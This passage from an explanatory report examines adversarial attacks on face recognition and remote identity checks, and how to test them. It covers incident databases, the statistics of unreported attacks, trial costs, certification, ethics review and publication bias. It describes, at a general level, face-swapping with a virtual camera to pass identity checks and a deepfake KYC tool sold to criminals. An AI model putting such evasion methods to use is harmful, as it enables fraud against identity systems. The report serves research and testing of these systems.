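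Collections like ATLAS include tests alongside crimes. Of the 11 cases in an early version of the list, *Case Studies Page*, at least five came from researchers or red teams, which are groups that attack a system to test it. For example, in PromptRiskDB's *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures*, MITRE's own red team used a physical attack to make a commercial service misidentify someone. The team in PromptRiskDB's *Microsoft Azure Service Disruption* had the target model and its data, which few criminals would have. PromptRiskDB labels entries "exercise" or "incident", but an "incident" may not record a particular attack. One from October 2024 concerns ProKYC, a tool sold to criminals that makes fake identity documents and matching selfie videos. The entry describes how a buyer could use the tool to open an account at a cryptocurrency exchange, so it documents a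 market for the tool rather than a particular break-in.

More recent entries appear to involve the same method as the tax fraud. SecurityBrief's *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (2025) reports that a red team at the biometric company iProov used face-swapping software and a virtual camera to pass remote identity checks in a test environment. iProov (2025) describes the result as a critical weakness "exposing users worldwide", but the company sells identity checks and so benefits from concern about them. The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) also studies face-swapping attacks on remote identity checks. These attacks replace the camera's picture entirely, so the attacker doesn't have to worry about printing, light or the fit of a pair of frames.

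### What an empty record proves

Suppose that an incident collection contains no case of a criminal wearing an adversarial pattern. For an attack to appear there, somebody has to notice it, work out how it was done, and make it public. Let *r* be the chance that all of this happens. If attacks enter the records independently, the Rule of 3 applies here too, and the 95% upper limit on the number of attacks, *N*, is

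*N* = 3 / *r*

If each of the three steps happens one time in ten, *r* is 0.001 and an empty collection is compatible with up to 3,000 attacks. If half of all attacks were recorded, the limit would be six.

The value of *r* probably differs between kinds of attack. Impersonation often leaves a victim, a missing sum of money or a login that the real user can deny. Successful dodging produces no match, so a camera operator has no reason to search the footage. A protester who gets past a police camera in a patterned shirt has no reason to report it either, and if the shirt fails, the police may have no reason to mention it. A lack of recorded attacks is therefore especially weak evidence about the wearable attacks that most of the trials tested.

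They are stronger evidence about email and web pages, where companies examine huge numbers of attacks and keep copies. If computed attacks made up a large share of phishing, analysts who sort thousands of pages by hand would probably have seen signs of them, despite the gap in the sample described above. This supports the claim that such attacks were uncommon at the time, but doesn't show that they would fail.

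An attacker who can get past a filter by blurring a logo doesn't need a more sophisticated method, but may need one when the filter improves. Raff and colleagues likewise argue that if companies strengthen only their ordinary security, attacks on the model will eventually become the easiest route. Attacks on models can also become easier to carry out. Nasr and colleagues argue that changing a few bytes to misdirect Gmail's filter was easier than hiding the malware from the scanner designed to find it. They withheld their attack code to prevent criminals from using it in real campaigns.

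Records of actual attacks can show things that a trial cannot, because in a trial the researcher chooses the attack and the wearers have nothing to gain from it. The tax case shows which weakness criminals chose, what they had to buy, and that their method worked against a whole system, including any staff who were supposed to supervise it.

But nobody knows how many times the fraudsters failed, how many of the faces they bought were unusable, or whether the platform rejected some groups of people more often than others. The success rate can't be calculated without the number of failed attempts. A trial records that number, and it can repeat each attempt without the attack to measure the attack's effect. A product's owner can get some of the realism of an actual attack and some of the measurements of a trial by having a red team make a fixed number of attempts on the live system. The team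 would have only the access a criminal would have, and the owner would publish both successes and failures.

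## What diverse trials cost and what stands in their way

A company that owns a face recognition product can pay a red team to attack it, but a university group that designs a shirt or a face-paint pattern usually has to recruit its own wearers and raters. The cost of a trial depends heavily on whether these participants can take part from home.

### An online rating study

Fazlija and colleagues recruited the raters for SCOOTER through Prolific, a website that finds paid participants for research, and paid its recommended rate of £9 an hour. They allowed 18 minutes for a session, so each person who finished earned £2.70, and 50 usable participants cost £135.

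They also paid the people they screened out: 10p for failing the colour vision test, 90p for failing the practice round and £1.73 for failing the attention checks. In one experiment, they invited 95 people and kept 61. Ten of the others failed the colour vision test, 14 the practice round and four the attention checks, and six left early or had technical problems. At that rate, paying people who failed screening would add about £17 to a study with 50 usable participants. The researchers estimated the total cost at about £215, and the platform's fee probably accounts for most of the rest.

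A convincing attack costs a little more to test because raters take longer over the images. For AdvPP, the attack that people found hardest to spot, the average session lasted 23 minutes and 36 seconds, which brought pay below £7 an hour. Fazlija and colleagues suggest paying each rater £3.00 to £3.30 in such cases, which adds £15 to £30 for 50 people.

The low-cost sample was not representative. Half of the participants were 29 or younger, and South African citizens were overrepresented. Participants had to be fluent in English and own a computer, since the study did not run on phones. Recruiting 50 people in each of four age groups would cost about £860 if all four were equally easy to recruit, but older people are probably harder to find on such a site.

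### Painting 240 faces

Face paint requires everyone to be in the same place. For *Adversarial Camouflage*, three painters worked on 20 people over two days. Each pattern took 5 to 10 minutes to paint and about as long to clean off. With three patterns, painting and cleaning took 30 to 60 minutes per person, not counting photography.

Suppose a team wants to compare four groups of 60 people, which is about enough to tell a 90% success rate from a 70% one. At the same pace, testing all 240 people would take 24 days. The main paper gives times but no wages, so the table assumes £30 for each participant, £20 an hour for each painter and for one photographer, and eight-hour days.

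| | 20 people | 240 people |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | £600 | £7,200 |
| Three painters | £960 | £11,520 |
| One photographer | £320 | £3,840 |
| Total | £1,880 | £22,560 |

This comes to £94 per person, excluding the paint, the room, recruitment and the researchers' time. If the team corrects strictly for comparing every pair of groups, it needs 90 people in each group, and the total rises to about £34,000.

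A better schedule could lower these figures. In Luxembourg, three people worked two eight-hour days, a total of 48 hours, but painting the 60 patterns took only 5 to 10 of those hours. Cleaning, photography and waiting presumably took up much of the rest. Three painters who never had to wait could finish 720 patterns in five days, even at ten minutes each. But at 56 pictures per person, as in Luxembourg, the photographer would have to take between five and six pictures a minute, so a realistic schedule would be longer than five days but shorter than the figures above.

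Recruiting participants may be harder than painting them. If one of the four groups makes up 5% of the people a university can easily reach, and half of those asked agree, the team must contact 2,400 people to find 60 from that group. Advertising through community organisations would take less effort, but the people who respond may differ from the rest of the group. The team should also consider whether ethnicity is the right way to divide people. If it suspects that paint looks different on camera when the skin is darker, it should measure skin tone and recruit by that.

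### What a certification laboratory needs

Under the FIDO Alliance's certification programme, a commercial laboratory measuring ordinary errors needs 25 or 245 people to test a component of a login device, and 25 or 100 to test software that checks faces remotely. It needs only 15 people for the spoofing tests at every level. If the software compares a selfie with a photographed identity document, the laboratory must also recruit people with different documents, such as passports and driving licences.

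An optional test compares demographic groups. It uses 245 people, who report their own age, gender and skin tone, with at least 50 in each group. The product must wrongly reject fewer than 6% of attempts in each of three age groups, two gender groups and three skin-tone groups. Each person counts towards one age group, one gender group and one skin-tone group, so the same 245 people cover all eight. This greatly reduces recruitment, but the test could miss a problem that affects only older women with dark skin, for example, because the 18 combinations of age, gender and skin tone average fewer than 14 people each.

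Participants can give their gender as "other", but FIDO does not analyse this group because it expects too few people in it. The demographic test covers only false rejections of honest users, so a product can pass it even if spoofing works much better against some groups than others.

The 245 people provide more data in a test of false acceptance than they would in a trial of an adversarial shirt. Software can compare each person's recording with everyone else's stored data, and 245 people make 29,890 pairs. A dodging trial can't multiply its data this way, because each additional wearer has to put on the attack. An impersonation trial could compare each wearer with all the other participants, but comparisons that share a wearer would not be independent.

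FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Certification Fees* lists a price of $12,000 for members and $18,000 for non-members to certify a biometric component. The fee applies to each certified implementation, according to *Biometric Certification Fees*, also from the FIDO Alliance. Independent laboratories run the tests and presumably charge separately. At the exchange rate that Fazlija and colleagues use, the trial with 240 painted faces would cost about $31,000, less than twice the non-member fee. That is a lot to spend on a single paper, but not for a company that wants to sell a product.

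Fime, a company whose laboratories run these tests, reports 2,100 attack attempts in the certification of one product. Trying 14 types of attack ten times against each of 15 people would give this number. FIDO recommends that an attempt take no more than 30 seconds, so the attempts alone would take at most 17.5 hours. But if each type needs a separate object for each person, the laboratory has to make 210 objects, which probably takes much longer. A researcher who uses one printed pattern for everybody avoids this work and can spend the money on more wearers.

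### Skills and ethics review

Diverse trials face obstacles besides cost. Albert and colleagues point out that machine learning researchers learn to test on datasets and may lack both the skills and the interest to run trials with people. A co-author from psychology or medical research could help with the skills, but wouldn't fix a lack of interest. The field also lacks diversity, so a team that tests an attack on its own members gets a narrow sample.

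US law requires ethics review for only some research on human subjects, although Albert and colleagues write that US researchers are "legally required to consult an institutional review board" whenever their research involves them. The Common Rule (45 CFR part 46) covers research that federal agencies conduct or support, and exempts some of it. A company that tests a patterned shirt with its own money would normally fall outside the rule, although other laws or a contract may require a review. Many universities require one for all research on people as a matter of policy, whoever pays for it.

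Where the rule does apply, researchers can't easily avoid it by calling their test a demonstration. A team that photographs a colleague in a shirt to illustrate its paper might argue that this is not research, but that is hard to sustain once the paper reports a success rate and suggests that it applies to other wearers, because the rule defines research in terms of generalisable knowledge.

These trials can pass ethics review. The ethics panel at the University of Luxembourg approved the face-paint trial, and Wenger and colleagues had approval for their backdoor trial with ten volunteers. But approval does not guarantee a good sample. Albert and colleagues cite research suggesting that boards reviewing work with large datasets concentrate on privacy and give little priority to fairness. A board may therefore check closely how a team stores its photographs and not question a sample made up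 entirely of graduate students.

### Who may keep the photographs

A trial of a face recognition attack produces many pictures of identifiable people, often labelled with their age, gender and ethnicity. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation prohibits using biometric data to identify people unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. If a participant later withdraws her consent, the researchers can delete their own copies of her photographs, but not the copies that others have downloaded.

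Both teams with ethics approval kept the faces private. Wenger and colleagues stored their 3,205 photographs on a secure server that only they used. Because of the ethics panel's decision, the Luxembourg team could not release its pictures of painted faces, and its paper shows only participants who explicitly asked to appear. This protects the volunteers but prevents other researchers from checking the results or testing a newer recognition model on the same faces.

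Fazlija and colleagues could publish their data more easily because their participants rated pictures of things other than themselves. They released more than 34,000 ratings without names, along with the images and their code. A team testing a wearable attack could release each wearer's similarity scores instead of the photographs. Other researchers could then recalculate the success rate at any threshold, but only for the models the team had tested.

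Consent forms should ask separately about taking photographs, printing them in a paper, sharing them with other researchers and using them to train models. Someone may be happy to help with an experiment but not want their face in a dataset that anyone can download.

### Physical risk

The infrared cap described earlier shone light at the wearer's face, and its designers recruited few volunteers because of the possible medical risk. A small sample limits how many people might be hurt, but it doesn't reduce the danger to each of them. The team could have measured the light at the skin and compared it with exposure limits before anyone wore the cap. Nobody should wear it if the light is unsafe, but if the light is safe, medical risk is no reason to recruit so few people. When some uncertainty remains, a trial can start with one or two people under medical supervision and recruit more only if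 nothing goes wrong.

Most wearable attacks carry much smaller risks, such as an allergic reaction to face paint. Researchers can screen for allergies, but they should then report how many people they turned away.

### Why failures disappear

Albert and colleagues suspect that failed attacks may be unpublishable. If so, the resulting bias is worst for small trials. Suppose that 40 laboratories each design a pattern that works on half of all people, and each tests its own pattern on three volunteers. About five laboratories will see their pattern work on all three. If only those five publish, readers will see five patterns with a 100% success rate and won't know about the other 35.

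With ten volunteers, a pattern like this would produce a perfect result less than once in a thousand trials. A researcher whose paper depends on a perfect result therefore has a reason not to recruit a fourth person. Recruiting more people also brings little reward. Albert and colleagues note that academics need many publications to advance, and that reviewers rarely penalise a paper for a narrow sample. Some funders and conferences ask for a statement about a project's wider effects, but these statements seldom go into depth.

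A journal could remove the incentive by reviewing the plan for a trial and agreeing to publish the results whatever they are. Testing more people would then not put publication at risk. This arrangement suits a large trial of an existing attack better than the early stages of designing a new attack, when most patterns fail for uninteresting reasons.

### The recommendations of the 2020 review

Besides a varied sample of wearers, Albert and colleagues ask for tests in several environments and from the front, side and back. Authors should consider who might use the attack and in what cultural setting, and describe their method well enough for others to repeat it. Journals and conferences should require authors to state the limits of their trials in the introduction and conclusions as well as the methods. The security conference PETS already requires authors to acknowledge limits concerning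 particular populations.

The review's demand on journals is the easiest to meet, because researchers can report that they tested only three wearers without running more trials. Such reporting should also reduce the exaggeration that the review criticises, though it adds no evidence about anybody else. Following the advice on recruitment would add evidence, but the review gives no budget and no target number beyond "no more testing on 1 participant". That is too strict as a general rule, since a test on one wearer can support the claim that an attack works on at least one person.

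### Risks to the people recruited

Albert and colleagues accept that inexperienced researchers may harm people from marginalised groups while trying to include them. They hope ethics boards can help prevent this, but they also report that the boards lack diversity and relevant training, which makes them a weak safeguard.

A trial might produce a file of faces labelled as belonging to sex workers or transgender people who volunteered to test a way of avoiding cameras. If the file leaked, or the police obtained it, it could do more harm than the attack would prevent.

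Leaving these people out is also a risk to them, because they may rely on a tool that nobody has tested on anyone like them. But including them doesn't always require photographs or labels. A camera responds to a person's skin, shape, clothing and movement, and sex work itself changes none of these. Researchers can recruit for the physical characteristics they think matter, without recording anything about people's work. Members of the surveilled group can advise on where they meet cameras, what they would be willing to wear and what would happen if it failed. When their own faces are needed, the team can calculate the scores on the day and then delete the pictures, though it couldn't then use those pictures to test later models.

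### Better trials and better attacks

A second objection is that careful testing also improves attacks. Albert and colleagues concede that it could help people evade law enforcement, and that others could use the same methods against the groups the research is meant to protect. They consider individual freedom more important than state security in this case, a political judgement that people may reject even if they accept all the evidence.

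The Luxembourg team argues that misuse is not a strong concern, because covering the face gives simpler and better anonymity than painting it. This is a reasonable point about criminals, but it also weakens the case for the paint, because a protester could cover her face too, unless the law forbids it or she wants people to recognise her. The team also mentions military uses, and the Luxembourg Army funded the work, so protesters are not the only intended users.

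The objection is strongest when a trial helps improve a design or shows which people and conditions suit an attack best, because an intruder could use that information to choose an accomplice. It is much weaker when a trial tests a published pattern and finds that it often fails. The Luxembourg trial showed that face paint worked far less well on people than on generated images, which should discourage protesters from relying on it and gives criminals little help. When a trial reveals a serious weakness, researchers can warn the system's maker before publishing, then publish the success rate without the pattern.

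### Cheaper designs

A trial can cost much less if researchers stop testing attacks that are clearly not good enough. Suppose a team wants to show that its face paint works on at least 90% of people, which requires it to work on everyone in a random sample of 29. The team can test people one at a time and give up the claim at the first failure. If the paint works on only half of all people, the team will test two people on average before stopping, which would cost about £190 at the rates assumed above, compared with about £2,700 for all 29.

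Stopping after a failure can't make the attack look better than it is, unlike recruiting more people until the result looks good. But testing only two people gives almost no idea of the true success rate, and even paint that works on 99% of people has about a one in four chance of failing the test. A team that wants to estimate the success rate has to keep testing until it reaches a number of people fixed in advance.

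Several laboratories could also share a large trial. Twelve teams could test 20 people each, for a total of 240, and no team would need more than a few days. They would have to agree on the patterns, distances, poses, thresholds and definition of success, and their painters and cameras would still differ. If results from people tested at the same laboratory have a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, and the 240 people give about as much information on the average success rate as 123 independent ones.

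When a study compares groups, every laboratory should recruit from all of the groups, so that most differences between laboratories affect each group equally. If one laboratory tested only young people and another only old people, nobody could tell whether a difference in results came from age or from the laboratories' different cameras.

Each team could run the same software on its own photographs and share only the scores, the outcomes with and without the attack, and the participant characteristics needed for the analysis. FIDO already uses a similar arrangement for products that run entirely in software. The vendor gives its program to the laboratory, which has sole control of it during the test, and the vendor may not receive or keep the test images. A table that lists age, height and ethnicity may still identify someone in a group of five, so teams should publish broad categories.

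FIDO also lets people take part remotely if the laboratory watches the whole session, usually through a video call on a second device. Researchers could adapt this by sending a shirt or a set of paint sticks to people in different regions. Doing without painters would save about half of the painted-face budget, and the trial would also show whether people can apply the pattern themselves. Phones and lighting would vary, which is useful for a claim about everyday use but makes it harder to compare two patterns. People without a suitable phone or private space could not take part.

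Mannequins cost little to test repeatedly. Because they stand still, they are useful for comparing patterns under identical conditions, like the cardboard cut-outs described earlier. A set in several sizes could show how a printed shirt stretches on a larger body, and therefore whether a later trial needs to recruit people by size. But mannequins don't walk, sweat or fold their arms over the pattern, so testing on them doesn't establish how often an attack works on people.

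The cheapest option is to narrow the claim. The Luxembourg team could say that its best pattern lowered average recognition accuracy from 99.5% to 80.2% in posed photographs of 20 people, and claim nothing about crowds or street cameras. That may be enough for an engineer deciding whether to investigate, but an organisation that wants to hand out face paint before a demonstration would have to pay for a larger trial or tell people how little anyone knows about the risk of failure.
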